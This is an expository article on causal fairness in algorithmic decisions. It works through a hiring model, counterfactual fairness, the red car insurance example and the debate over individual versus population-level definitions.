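# Individual and group causal fairness: measuring how a protected attribute affects decisions and outcomes

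## Causal models and the questions they can answer

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, whose influence on decisions is under moral or legal scrutiny. Causal fairness is the study of how such an attribute affects decisions about people and what happens to them afterwards. A difference between groups in hiring, lending or university admissions does not by itself show what caused it. Researchers therefore model how the attribute influences a decision, and use the model to work out what would have happened had the attribute been different. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) was among the first papers to bring this approach to machine learning. Its test requires that a prediction about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to another group.

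Suppose a firm turns down a woman for an engineering job, and she asks whether it would have accepted her had she been a man. A regulator looking into the same firm asks whether sex lowers women's acceptance rate. The answer to one question does not settle the other, because the woman is asking about one person with her training, age and interview, while the regulator is asking about an average over many people. Sex could lower women's acceptance rate at this firm and still have made no difference to her, if the firm would have rejected her as a man too. Neither she nor the regulator can get an answer from the firm's acceptance rates alone, since those rates also reflect any other differences between the men and women who apply.

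### A small hiring model

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that determines its value from its causes and from factors outside the model. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses a formal definition from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has four parts: the observed variables, the unobserved factors U, a function that produces each observed variable, and a probability distribution over U. Its hiring example includes gender, age and education. The model below uses similar variables with invented numbers.

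- A is sex: 0 for a woman, 1 for a man.
- Z is age: 0 for under forty, 1 for over forty.
- M is years of technical training.
- D is the firm's decision: 1 if it hires the applicant, 0 if not.

Two equations do most of the work:

M = A + U₁

D = 1 if the score M + A + 2Z + U₂ is at least 5, and 0 otherwise

The factor U₁ is the number of years of training a person would have had as a woman, from zero to four, each equally likely. Being a man adds a year of training, perhaps because schools steer boys towards technical subjects. U₂ is the impression the applicant makes at interview, either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The firm then adds one point for being a man and two points for being over forty.

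Half the applicants are men. Three quarters of the men and one quarter of the women are over forty. The firm recruits through two channels, one of which brings in mostly older men and the other mostly younger women. The model treats the channel as an unobserved common cause of sex and age, neither of which causes the other.

The graph of the model shows the causal links but not the numbers. It has an arrow into each variable from every variable in its equation: A → M, M → D, A → D and Z → D. A dashed, two-headed arrow between A and Z shows that they have a common origin. Training (M) is a mediator, a variable that A influences and that influences the decision. Age (Z) is a confounder, a variable that is associated with A but not caused by it, and that also influences the decision.

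The arrows missing from a causal graph matter more than the ones drawn. As Plečko and Bareinboim point out, an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another, whereas a missing arrow rules the dependence out. The hiring graph has no arrow from age to training, so anyone who uses it assumes that age does not affect applicants' training. In a real case, an expert witness could reasonably dispute that assumption.

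The unobserved factors U stand for everything outside the model that makes people differ. Once they have definite values, the equations determine one age, one amount of training and one decision, so one full setting of U stands for one person. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe such a unit more exactly as "a person at a particular instant in time". The hiring model allows only forty kinds of applicant (five values of U₁, two of U₂, and four combinations of sex and age), and it treats two applicants of the same kind as the same person. This is crude, but having so few kinds makes it possible to check every figure by hand.

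### The observed gap and the effect of an intervention

Adding up the chances of U₁ and U₂ gives the share of applicants the firm hires in each combination of sex and age.

| | Under forty | Over forty |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 10% | 50% |
| Men | 50% | 90% |

The firm's records show the rates for the men and women who actually apply. Three quarters of the men are in the over-forty column, so their overall rate is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%. Only a quarter of the women are in that column, and their overall rate is 20%. The observed gap, written P(D = 1 | A = 1) − P(D = 1 | A = 0), is 60 percentage points.

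Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero, whatever its cause. Kusner and colleagues state it for predictions and others for decisions, but both versions require equal rates in the groups that A defines. Much of its appeal is that checking it takes only two rates and no causal model. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, link a looser version to the four-fifths rule in US disparate-impact law, under which one group's rate should be at least 80% of the other's. The women's rate at this firm is 25% of the men's. Carey and Wu also warn that statistical measures of this sort offer a guarantee to the "average" member of a group but not to any individual, so even if the firm met the requirement, the rejected applicant would learn little about her own case.

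The regulator wants to know how sex affects hiring, but part of the 60-point gap exists because the men are older and the firm favours older applicants. An intervention removes that part. Intervening on A in the model means replacing the equation that normally produces A with a fixed value, usually written do(A = 1), while leaving all the other equations and unobserved factors unchanged. If every applicant were a man and the ages stayed as they are, with half the pool over forty, the firm would hire 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90%, or 70%. If every applicant were a woman, it would hire 30%. The effect of sex on the acceptance rate is therefore 40 points, and the other 20 points of the observed gap come from age.

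A firm could fail demographic parity even when sex has no effect. If we remove A from both equations, men get no extra training and no extra point. Applicants under forty then succeed 10% of the time and those over forty 50%, whatever their sex. The firm still hires 40% of the men and 20% of the women, because a larger share of the men are over forty. Whether the firm should reward age is a fair question, but the regulator set out to investigate a different complaint.

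The same split appears with continuous variables. Loftus and colleagues use three equations in which Z is a common cause of A and Y:

Z = U_Z

A = aZ + U_A

Y = bA + cZ + U_Y

Setting A to the value x gives Y an average of bx, but observing that A equals x gives a different average, because a high A tends to occur with a high Z, which also raises Y directly. When the three unobserved factors are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the observed average is bx + acx/(a² + 1). With all three coefficients equal to 1, the average is 1.5x under observation and x under intervention, and the difference is due entirely to confounding.

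Setting the applicants' sex is an operation on the model's equations. Plečko and Bareinboim say in a footnote that no one intends or believes in setting a protected attribute literally. Whether the operation corresponds to anything sensible in the world has long been disputed.

The size of an intervention's effect doesn't show how the effect arises. Plečko and Bareinboim build two models of university admissions, based on data from the University of California, Berkeley, in which men's admission rate is 14 percentage points above women's. In one model, being a man raises the chance of applying to a science department by 20 points, applying to science raises the chance of admission by 70 points, and the university ignores sex when it decides, so the gap is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. In the other, the choice of department has no influence on admission, and the university adds 14 points to every man's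 chance of admission. Neither model has a confounder, so intervening on sex also changes the admission rate by 14 points in both. A court would be unlikely to treat the two universities alike, and distinguishing them requires splitting the effect into direct and indirect parts.

### One applicant in three steps

Answering the rejected applicant's question requires a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened to her had A been different. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) compares the three quantities in a hiring case: the hiring rate among female applicants, the rate if all the candidates had been female, and the chance that a given woman would have got the job had she been male. Only the last starts from facts about someone who has already applied.

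Say she is under forty, has three years of technical training, and received a score of 3. Pearl's method has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

1. **Infer her unobserved factors.** She is a woman, so M = 0 + U₁, and three years of training means U₁ = 3. Her score is M + A + 2Z + U₂ = 3 + 0 + 0 + U₂, so U₂ = 0. She had a good deal of training for a woman in this pool and made a poor impression at interview.
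2. **Change A.** Replace A = 0 with A = 1. Her age, U₁ and U₂ stay as they were, since A causes none of them.
3. **Recompute what follows.** Her training becomes 1 + 3 = 4 years. Her score becomes 4 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 5, which reaches the threshold. As a man she would have got the job.

If an auditor changed only the entry for sex in the applicant's file, without recomputing her training, it would stay at three years. Her score would be 3 + 1 = 4, and the firm would still reject her. This would answer a narrower question about how the firm treats a man with the same file. The applicant's own question, on this reading, also includes the effect of the extra year of training she would have had as a man.

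An individual-level effect is the difference that changing A makes for one setting of U, and the group-level effect is the average of these differences. Among the women in the model, 20% would get the job as women or as men, 40% would get it only as men, and 40% would get it in neither case. The average effect is therefore 40 points, which matches the result of the intervention. Of the women the firm rejects, half lost the job because of their sex. We can tell which half this applicant is in from her file and the equations, but not from the regulator's figure of 40 points, even though that figure is correct.

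*Machine learning fairness notions* contains a worked example of the same kind, with a score in place of a yes-or-no decision. Job experience is 0.1 × A + 0.9 × seriousness, and the hiring score is 0.7 × experience + 0.3 × diligence. John has experience of 0.6 and a score of 0.55. Solving the equations backwards gives him a seriousness of 5/9 and a diligence of 13/30, so as a woman he would have had experience of 0.5 and a score of 0.48. Marie, with experience of 0.61 and a score of 0.65, would have scored 0.72 as a man. Both scores change by 0.07, and so would anybody else's, because in linear equations like these the effect of A does not depend on U. Every applicant in the hiring model also moves by the same amount, two points, but whether that takes them over the threshold differs from person to person.

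The first step does not always yield a single answer. Suppose a second rejected woman, also under forty, has two years of training and no recorded score. Her U₁ is 2, but her U₂ could be 0 or 1, since the firm would have rejected her either way. As a man she would have had three years of training and a score of 4 or 5. From the model we can conclude only that she would have had an even chance of being accepted. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) allows the first step to return a set of values. Kusner and colleagues instead start from a probability distribution over U, update it on what is known about the person, and use the updated distribution in the other two steps.

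All of this compares a person with herself had A taken a different value. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses the term "individual fairness" differently, for the non-causal idea that a decision-maker should treat any two people similarly if they are similar by an agreed measure suited to the task.

A counterfactual also depends on every assumption in the model that produced it. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026), which works through the steps for an example about a man's nationality and income, notes that the result would change with a different graph or different equations. For the first applicant, changing one equation is enough. If schools did not steer boys towards technical subjects, the training equation would be M = U₁. She would then also have had three years of training as a man, her score would have been 4, and the firm would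 have rejected her.

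## Effects on one person and the test of counterfactual fairness

Let D(a, u) stand for the decision that the equations produce for person u when we set A to a. The individual-level total effect of sex on the decision is then

D(1, u) − D(0, u)

For a yes-or-no decision, this effect is 1, 0 or −1. It is 1 for the rejected applicant with three years of training, whom the firm would have hired if she had been a man. It would be −1 for an applicant the firm would hire as a woman but not as a man, though the invented firm has no such applicants. The effect is "total" because it includes every route from sex to the decision, both the point the firm adds for men and the extra year of training. Plečko and Bareinboim regard effects on single units as the finest level for describing discrimination, since they involve no averaging.

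A fairness test has to work for everyone who might face a decision rule, including people for whom the decision-maker knows only part of u. Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva therefore stated their test in terms of probabilities.

### The definition

A predictor is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y, every possible combination of x and a, and every other value a′ that A can take. This is the notation of Loftus and colleagues. The 2017 paper has A ← a as a subscript instead, with the same meaning.

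- Ŷ is the prediction, as distinct from Y, the outcome it forecasts.
- a is the person's actual value of the protected attribute, and a′ is the alternative.
- X stands for the other observed attributes, and x for this person's values of them. In the hiring model these are age and training.
- U stands for the unobserved factors. It is a capital letter because the person's file usually leaves some doubt about them.
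- Ŷ(a′, U) is the prediction after we set A to a′ and recompute everything that A influences, which may include parts of X.
- The bar means "given that". What follows it is the evidence about U, and it is the same on both sides because both sides concern the same person.

The condition X = x describes the person as she actually is. It does not hold her training constant when A changes.

The firm's own rule fails the test, with D in place of Ŷ. Suppose a woman under forty has four years of training and her file does not record how her interview went. Her score is 4 or 5, so she has an even chance of being hired. As a man she would have had five years of training and a score of 6 or 7, and the firm would have hired her for certain. For D = 1, the left-hand side is 1/2 and the right-hand side is 1.

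A related measure from Pearl, the probability of sufficiency, also takes the actual decision as evidence. If the firm rejected this woman, her interview must have gone badly, and the probability that the firm would have decided differently had she been a man is 1. Kusner and colleagues think this measure is useful for assessing an existing practice but reject it for building a predictor, because a predictor that hasn't been designed yet has no output to use as evidence.

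Their appendix also contains a stricter version of the definition:

P(Ŷ(a, U) = Ŷ(a′, U) | X = x, A = a) = 1

A stricter version of counterfactual fairness requires each person's actual and counterfactual predictions to be equal with certainty, whereas the main definition only requires them to have the same distribution. Suppose a lender adds a random number to every credit score, and the causal model draws a separate number for each value of the protected attribute A. A person's two scores can then have exactly the same distribution but will almost never be equal. Kusner and colleagues preferred the main definition, partly because they doubted that such noise would be unfair.

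For many predictors, the choice between the two versions makes no difference. If a program computes one fixed output from each file, the actual prediction given the file is a single number. The alternative prediction has the same distribution only if it always equals that number, so the program passes both versions or neither. This assumes that the model holds all of a person's unobserved factors fixed when A changes.

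Neither version requires a predictor to be accurate. Silva (2024) points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that a predictor that flips a coin is counterfactually fair.

### What a fair predictor may use

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that A does not cause, directly or indirectly. Let W be such a variable. Neither A nor anything A influences appears in the equations that produce W. Replacing the equation for A therefore leaves W unchanged for every person, so W(a, u) = W(a′, u). A predictor g(W) therefore has the same value under a and a′ for every u. The two predictions then have the same distribution, as the definition requires, regardless of how probable each value of u is given the file.

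Age is such a variable in the hiring model. A firm that hired everyone over forty and nobody else would pass the test, even though it would hire three quarters of the men and one quarter of the women. Anyone who finds this unacceptable can treat age as a second protected attribute. Silva calls that choice a value judgement, and the definition does not determine it.

Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, use the same set of variables in a method for checking classifiers. In their example, a classifier gives a married man with a doctorate, a salary of 65,000 and five years' experience a 60% chance of a loan. To test what would have happened if he were divorced, they change his marital status, drop the variables it influences (his salary and experience), and run the classifier on the rest. The result is again 60%, so the classifier passes for this man.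 The method needs no structural equations, but it compares a prediction that uses salary and experience with one that doesn't, and a real lender would see some salary for the divorced man too.

The lemma covers unobserved factors as well as recorded variables, which matters because sex and race influence most of what a file records. Unobserved factors come from outside the model, so A does not cause them, even when an analyst has to infer them from variables that A does cause. In the hiring model, the analyst calculates U₁ from training and sex, using U₁ = M − A. For the first applicant, this gives 3 − 0 = 3 as a woman and 4 − 1 = 3 as a man, so her sex does not influence U₁ even though the analyst needs to know it to calculate U₁.

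A predictor built on U₁ will give different predictions for some people with identical files. A woman with three years of training has a U₁ of 3, and a man with three years has a U₁ of 2, so a predictor that rises with U₁ rates her above him. Kusner and colleagues accept this because their definition does not compare different people with the same training.

Silva uses this feature to answer an objection from Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic. They imagine a law school applicant with a disability that halves the time she can study, and worry that a counterfactually fair predictor would treat her as an average applicant without the disability. Silva builds a predictor that puts positive weight on two scores for each applicant, the one they would get with the disability and the one they would get without it. Suppose the applicant with the disability and another without it both actually scored 160.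 Without the disability she would have scored at least 160, and with it the other applicant would have scored at most 160. Each of her two scores is therefore at least as high as the other applicant's matching score, and so her prediction is at least as high too. The argument depends on the disability never raising anyone's score.

### The red car

The best-known example in the 2017 paper concerns an insurer that sets prices by predicting accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. With A for racial group, U for aggressiveness, X for the preference for red cars and Y for accidents, the model is

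X = αA + βU

Y = γU

None of the coefficients is zero, and A and U are independent, with variances v_A and v_U.

Suppose the insurer leaves race out and fits a linear regression of Y on X. The slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X:

λ = βγv_U / (α²v_A + β²v_U)

Apart from a constant, the prediction is λX, which equals λ(αA + βU). Changing A from 0 to 1 while holding U fixed shifts the prediction by λα. This is not zero, so the predictor is counterfactually unfair.

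Now suppose the insurer includes race. The first equation gives U = (X − αA)/β, and putting this into the second gives

Y = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A

This holds exactly, so a regression of Y on X and A finds these two coefficients. To see what the prediction depends on, replace X with αA + βU:

(γ/β)(αA + βU) − (αγ/β)A = γU

The two terms in A cancel, so the prediction depends only on aggressiveness. It is therefore counterfactually fair, even though race is one of its inputs.

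This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the difference. α and β are 1 and γ is 100, so an aggressive driver costs the insurer $100 a year more than a calm one. A and U are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both variances are then 1/4, and λ is 50. The amounts below are added to a basic premium.

| Driver | X | Extra cost to insurer | Extra charge, using X alone | Extra charge, using X and A |
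|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, group 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Calm, group 1 | 1 | $0 | $50 | $0 |
| Aggressive, group 0 | 1 | $100 | $50 | $100 |
| Aggressive, group 1 | 2 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An insurer that never asks about race would still charge each driver $50 more if they were in group 1 than if they were in group 0. The two drivers in the middle rows have the same taste in cars, one because of group and the other because of temperament, and the insurer cannot distinguish them without knowing their race.

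Researchers call leaving out the protected attribute "fairness through unawareness". Although race has no effect on accidents in this example, leaving it out creates unfairness, which the insurer can remove by using race. Doing so could be legally awkward, since Plečko and Bareinboim describe the American doctrine of disparate treatment as prohibiting the use of the protected attribute in a decision.

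Including A in the regression works here only because race has no effect on Y. Kusner and colleagues also consider a university that predicts its students' later success when social discrimination affects that success, so that Y = γU + ηA. A regression on X and A then returns γU + ηA, and changing A changes the prediction by η. The same problem arises when a city predicts arrests from where people live, if segregation influences where they live and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods leads to more arrests. In both cases the regression reproduces an effect that a fair predictor should leave out. The remedy is to estimate U first and then predict Y from U without A.

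### Three strengths of assumption

Estimating U requires assumptions about how A influences the rest of the file. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumptions, each stronger than the last.

At Level 1, the predictor uses only recorded variables that A does not cause. The modeller needs to know which variables lie downstream of A but needs no equations. This restriction may leave almost nothing to use. The hiring firm could use only age, and in the law school data from Kusner and colleagues' experiment, no recorded variable qualified.

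At Level 2, the modeller assumes that grades and test scores depend on race, sex, chance and an unobserved cause, such as the student's knowledge. The modeller infers a probability distribution over her knowledge from her file, and the predictor uses that distribution. Silva stresses that the choice of unobserved cause must be based on explicit domain knowledge. A quantity constructed to be statistically independent of A need not correspond to anything that causes grades.

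Level 2 has another problem when the file does not determine U. The algorithm in the 2017 paper then reports the average of the predictor over the values U might have, and this average can be unfair even if the predictor depends only on U. Suppose half of all people are talented, women pass a test only if they are talented, and men always pass. A woman who passes is certainly talented, so her expected talent is 1. As a man she would also have passed, but since all men pass, her expected talent would be 1/2. Her talent is the same in both cases, but the reported average changes because it depends on the test result and on sex, so the lemma does not apply to it.

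At Level 3, the model is fully deterministic, with each variable equal to a function of its causes plus an error term. In the hiring model, an analyst could regress training on sex and use the residual, which equals U₁ apart from a constant. This approach extracts the most information from the file, but it also relies the most on an untestable assumption, that a person's error term would have been the same had A been different. Silva compares the equation X = A + ε with one in which each value of A has its own error term. No experiment can distinguish the two, yet a predictor can be counterfactually fair under one and unfair under the other.

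### Three readings of the definition

Plečko and Bareinboim argue that the definition is ambiguous. It could be about a particular person, whose unobserved factors have one definite value u, or about a probability distribution over people. They write out three versions, which in the notation used above are:

- Unit-level: Ŷ(a, u) = Ŷ(a′, u) for every person u.
- Unit-level with probabilities: P(Ŷ(a, u) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, u) = y | X = x, A = a) for every person u.
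- Population-level: P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a), with no particular person specified.

They prove that the two unit-level versions are equivalent. Once u has a definite value, the equations determine both predictions, so every probability is 0 or 1 and the file adds no information. The population-level version is weaker. For a yes-or-no prediction, the difference between its two sides is

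Σ [Ŷ(a, u) − Ŷ(a′, u)] P(u | x, a)

where the sum runs over all u. This is an average of individual effects among people with the same file, and it can be zero because positive and negative effects cancel. Plečko and Bareinboim take the 2017 formula to be the unit-level version with probabilities. They add that the same paper elsewhere describes a distribution of possible predictions for an individual, which makes sense only at the population level.

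An equation from Loftus and colleagues shows how much the versions can differ. Half of all people have U = 1, and their result equals A. The other half have U = 0, and their result is 1 − A. If the file contains no information about U, everyone has an even chance of a favourable result whatever their A, so the population-level condition holds. Yet every person would have got the opposite result had A been different. Loftus and colleagues use the example against tests based on the average effects of interventions, but it applies equally to the population-level condition.

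Silva, one of the original authors, has replied to the criticism. He says that the capital U in the formula denotes a random variable, and that the formula means the population-level version. The algorithm in the paper draws samples of U, which would make no sense if U were one known value. He blames part of the confusion on Pearl, who uses u both as a label for a person and as a value of a random variable. He explains that the authors considered the unit-level version but decided against it because they wanted the formula to show that a predictor may use A and X.

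He still maintains that the definition is about individuals, because both sides of its equation concern the same people under two values of A, whereas comparing men and women with the same X compares different people. He concedes that the population-level condition can hold when the unit-level one fails, but says this happens only in "essentially useless scenarios", such as a predictor that uses a different source of random noise for each value of A.

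The two sides agree on the mathematics. Plečko and Bareinboim are right that the published condition is an average over people with the same file, and that calling it "individual-level" can lead readers to expect more. Silva is right that this rarely matters for a designed predictor, since a program with one fixed output per file passes both the averaged and individual versions or fails both. It matters more when auditing human decisions. An interviewer may react to an accent that no file records, favourably in men and unfavourably in women, and these reactions could cancel out among applicants with the same file.

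*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) gave the conditions different names before the dispute, which helps to tell them apart. It ranks "individual counterfactual fairness", which must hold for each person, above "conditional counterfactual fairness", which must hold on average given the data, followed by equality of averages over the whole population. Usage still varies. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) states the definition for a fixed value of U, while *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) defines the effect given a person's observed traits.

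Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) move further from the unit level in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. They use a Level 2 model in which a student's coursework depends on gender, ability and chance events such as a distracting neighbour. To find the counterfactual, they hold the student's ability fixed but redraw the chance events. They prove that counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity at each level of ability, meaning that among students of equal ability, predictions must have the same distribution for each gender.

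Their best fair predictor first ranks a student's predicted grade among students of the same gender and ability. It then averages the grades predicted at that rank for each gender, weighted by the size of each group. Whether a student would get the same prediction if her gender were different depends on what one assumes about chance. If chance is drawn afresh, she would almost certainly have a different rank and get a different prediction, so the predictor fails the stricter version of the definition. If she would keep her rank, her prediction would be the same and the predictor passes.

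## Average effects on groups and what averaging hides

Being male raised the invented firm's acceptance rate by an average of 40 percentage points. Some applicants would have got the job only as men, and sex made no difference for the rest. Many other combinations of individual effects could produce the same average, including some in which certain applicants would have got the job only as women.

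### The ladder from everyone to one person

Let E stand for whatever we know about a set of people, for example that they are women or that they are under forty. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the average effect of A on the decision among those people is

P(D(1) = 1 | E) − P(D(0) = 1 | E) = Σ [D(1, u) − D(0, u)] P(u | E)

where the sum runs over all u. The square bracket is the individual effect for person u, and P(u | E) is the share of such people in the set. The proof is short. Once u is fixed, D(1, u) is either 0 or 1, so the hiring rate if everyone in the set were a man is the combined share of those u for whom D(1, u) = 1. The same holds for D(0, u), and subtracting one sum from the other gives the formula.

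Plečko and Bareinboim describe this as drawing a person from the set and then running the equations for that person. Knowing more about the set changes who might be drawn, but the effect of sex on any given person depends only on the equations. Group-level effects are therefore all weighted averages of the same individual effects and differ only in their weights.

Making E more specific gives a ladder of effects. The last column shows the total effect of sex at the invented firm.

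| Who is averaged over | What E contains | Example | Effect of being a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| The population | Nothing | All applicants | 40 points |
| One protected group | A | Women | 40 points |
| People sharing background traits | Z | Applicants under forty | 40 points |
| People sharing all observed traits | A, Z and M | Women under forty with two years of training | 50 points |
| One person | u | The rejected applicant with three years of training | Hired instead of rejected |

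The top three rungs give the same effect because sex changes the hiring rate by the same amount in both age groups. The fourth differs because it also takes training into account. Among women under forty, the effect is zero for those with no training or one year, 50 points for those with two years, 100 points for those with three and 50 points for those with four. The five groups are equally large, so the average is (0 + 0 + 50 + 100 + 50)/5 = 40 points. A lawyer who knew only this average would understate the case of a woman with three years of training and overstate that of a woman with none.

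E can also include the decision itself. Pearl's probability of sufficiency considers people the firm rejected, and his probability of necessity considers people it hired. For men, the probability of necessity is the share of those hired whom the firm would have rejected had they been women. The firm hires 80% of its male applicants and would have hired 40% of those applicants had they been women. No applicant does better as a woman, so the share is half.

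### Splitting the observed gap

The 60-point gap in the firm's records is not an average of individual effects, because it compares men with women, and they are different people. To split it, add and subtract the rate at which the firm would hire its female applicants if they were men:

P(D = 1 | A = 1) − P(D = 1 | A = 0)
= [P(D(1) = 1 | A = 0) − P(D(0) = 1 | A = 0)]
+ [P(D(1) = 1 | A = 1) − P(D(1) = 1 | A = 0)]

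The first bracket is the average effect of sex among women. The second compares the male applicants with the female applicants as if all of them were men, and Plečko and Bareinboim call it the spurious effect. Written out person by person, it is

Σ D(1, u) [P(u | A = 1) − P(u | A = 0)]

This expression changes the mix of people without changing anyone's sex. At the invented firm, 20% of women are hired. If they were men and their ages were unchanged, 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 90% = 60% would be hired. Of the actual men, 80% are hired. The gap of 60 points is thus 40 points of causal effect and 20 points that arise because the men are older.

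The earlier split into 40 and 20 points used the whole population instead. The causal part, 40 points, was the effect of the intervention. The spurious part, 20 points, was the sum of the gaps between each group's observed rate and its rate under intervention. Women were 10 points below 30%, and men were 10 points above 70%. The two splits agree here but can differ in other cases.

A disparity that is "spurious" in the technical sense can still be harmful. A lender that refuses applicants from certain districts may turn away far more members of one racial group even if, in the lender's model, race has no causal effect on where anybody lives. Plečko and Bareinboim say a fairness analysis should measure this disparity, and they criticise counterfactual fairness for missing it. Loftus and colleagues disagree. They do not call a prediction unfair on account of A if a common cause of A and the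 prediction explains the association, and they say anyone who objects to the prediction should treat the common cause as another protected attribute.

Kusner and colleagues had similarly suggested protecting the causes of A, so that if race is protected and a mother's race is a cause of it, her race is protected too. Plečko and Bareinboim reply that analysts often cannot name the causes. In the COMPAS data, a standard dataset on criminal defendants and their risk of reoffending, race is associated with both age and sex, but the dataset does not record any common cause that would explain this. This is a stronger objection to requiring analysts to list every cause of A than to protecting age directly, which a firm can do without knowing why age and sex go together. But the firm could then not reward age at all, even where it had a good job-related reason to.

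### More and less powerful measures

An analyst who finds an average effect of zero can conclude more on some rungs than on others. Plečko and Bareinboim formalize this as power. They first require a measure to be zero whenever the causal mechanism it is meant to detect is absent. The observed gap fails this requirement because it can be large even when sex has no effect. Of two measures that meet the requirement, one is more powerful than the other if, in every model, a zero on the first guarantees a zero on the second. A zero on a given rung means zero for every group on that rung, so for background traits it means zero at every age.

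Moving down the ladder generally increases power, because the average effect for a large group is built from the averages for its parts. If the effect is zero among women and zero among men, it must be zero in the population. The step between the second and third rungs also requires the assumption that women and men of the same age do not otherwise differ in relevant unobserved factors. Without it, a zero effect at every age does not guarantee a zero effect among women. Plečko and Bareinboim's standard model, in which the background traits Z account for all confounding, includes this assumption.

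The main example is a start-up that hires on sex, age and whether the applicant has a PhD. An unobserved factor makes some applicants more likely to be both male and older. Thirty per cent of applicants have a PhD, regardless of sex or age, and having one raises the probability of being hired by 1/6. The firm adds another 20 percentage points only for younger men and older women. Averaging over PhD status, which contributes 0.3 × 1/6 = 5 percentage points, gives these hiring rates:

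| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5% | 25% |
| Men | 25% | 5% |

The example concerns the direct effect of sex, which is the effect that does not pass through any mediator. In the example, sex does not influence who has a PhD, so the direct effect equals the total effect.

- **Everyone.** Half the applicants are younger and half are older. The average effect of being a man is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 0.
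- **Women.** About 59% of the women are younger, because the unobserved factor ties being female to being younger. Their average effect is 0.59 × 20 − 0.41 × 20, or about 3.6 points.
- **Younger applicants.** The effect is 20 points in favour of men.
- **Older applicants.** The effect is 20 points in favour of women.

An analyst who stopped at the first rung would find no effect, even though sex appears in the equation for hiring. Plečko and Bareinboim note in a footnote that a larger sample would not help, since the population average really is zero. An analyst at the second rung would correctly detect a problem, but the 3.6-point effect is a poor measure of how badly the firm treats any particular woman, because it mostly reflects the age mix. If half the women had been older, their average effect would also have been zero.

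By symmetry, about 59% of the men are older, and being men lowers their hiring rate by 3.6 points on average. Each sex would therefore be hired slightly more often as the other. Both sexes are actually hired at a rate of about 13%, so the firm also satisfies demographic parity. The observed gap is zero, but the two ways of splitting it now give different results. In the population split, the causal and spurious parts are both zero, while in the split based on women, a causal effect of 3.6 points cancels a spurious effect of −3.6 points.

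A younger woman and an older man could both have a good complaint against this firm, but neither could support it with the firm's overall figures. Because the firm records age, they could use the figures for their own age groups instead. An average effect of 20 points among younger applicants means that at least one in five of them would get the job as a man but not as a woman.

Measuring effects within narrower groups can also help a defendant. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a start-up adds 10 percentage points to a man's chance of being hired, but only if his education score is below 20. The average direct effect is about nine points in favour of men. The company argues in court that it mainly wants highly educated staff and does not discriminate among them. It is right about applicants scoring above 20, for whom the direct effect is zero. Women scoring below 20 can still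 complain of a 10-point disadvantage, which the average slightly understates.

### A coin that decides who gains

Averaging over smaller groups reveals opposing effects only if some recorded variable separates the people who gain from the people who lose. In the earlier example from Loftus and colleagues, no recorded variable does, because U acts as a fair coin that makes the decision equal A for half of all people and 1 − A for the rest.

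| | Share of people | Decision if A = 0 | Decision if A = 1 | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| U = 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The average effect is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0, yet changing A reverses every decision. If U is also unrelated to everything on file, the average is zero on each of the top four rungs, and only the bottom rung shows an effect.

A second firm ignores A and hires everyone with U = 1. Both firms hire half of each group, and would still do so if A were assigned at random. Yet the protected attribute affects every decision at the first firm and none at the second. The averages are the same at both firms because they depend only on the hiring rates with A set to 1 and with A set to 0, whereas an individual effect depends on both decisions for the same person.

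Loftus and colleagues use the example to criticise a criterion from Kilbertus and colleagues, which requires only that a prediction have the same distribution under do(A = 0) and do(A = 1). Kusner and colleagues had already objected that a rule could meet this kind of criterion while discriminating strongly against half of all people and strongly in favour of the other half. They point out that the claim that real decision-makers don't behave like this is itself counterfactual, and they would rather have it stated openly as an assumption.

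It is hard to imagine a real rule that reverses everybody's decision, but easier to imagine effects that partly cancel, as with the interviewer who reacts to accents. There are still good reasons to work with averages. Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) base their method for repairing training data, *CAPUCHIN*, on interventions because they argue that nobody can estimate individual counterfactuals from data. But they warn that a single comparison over the whole population can miss discrimination against groups.

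### Equal files, different people

The opposite error is to find an effect when nobody is affected. Kusner and colleagues give an example with one equation and one predictor:

X = A + U

Ŷ = λU, where λ is not zero

A does not cause U, so changing A leaves every person's prediction at λU. All individual effects are zero. Now suppose an analyst sets A to a, looks at the people who end up with X = x, and compares them with the people who have X = x when A is set to a′. The first group has U = x − a and the second has U = x − a′. The difference in their average predictions is

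λ(x − a) − λ(x − a′) = λ(a′ − a)

which is not zero. (The 2017 paper prints λ(a − a′), but its own equations give the opposite sign.)

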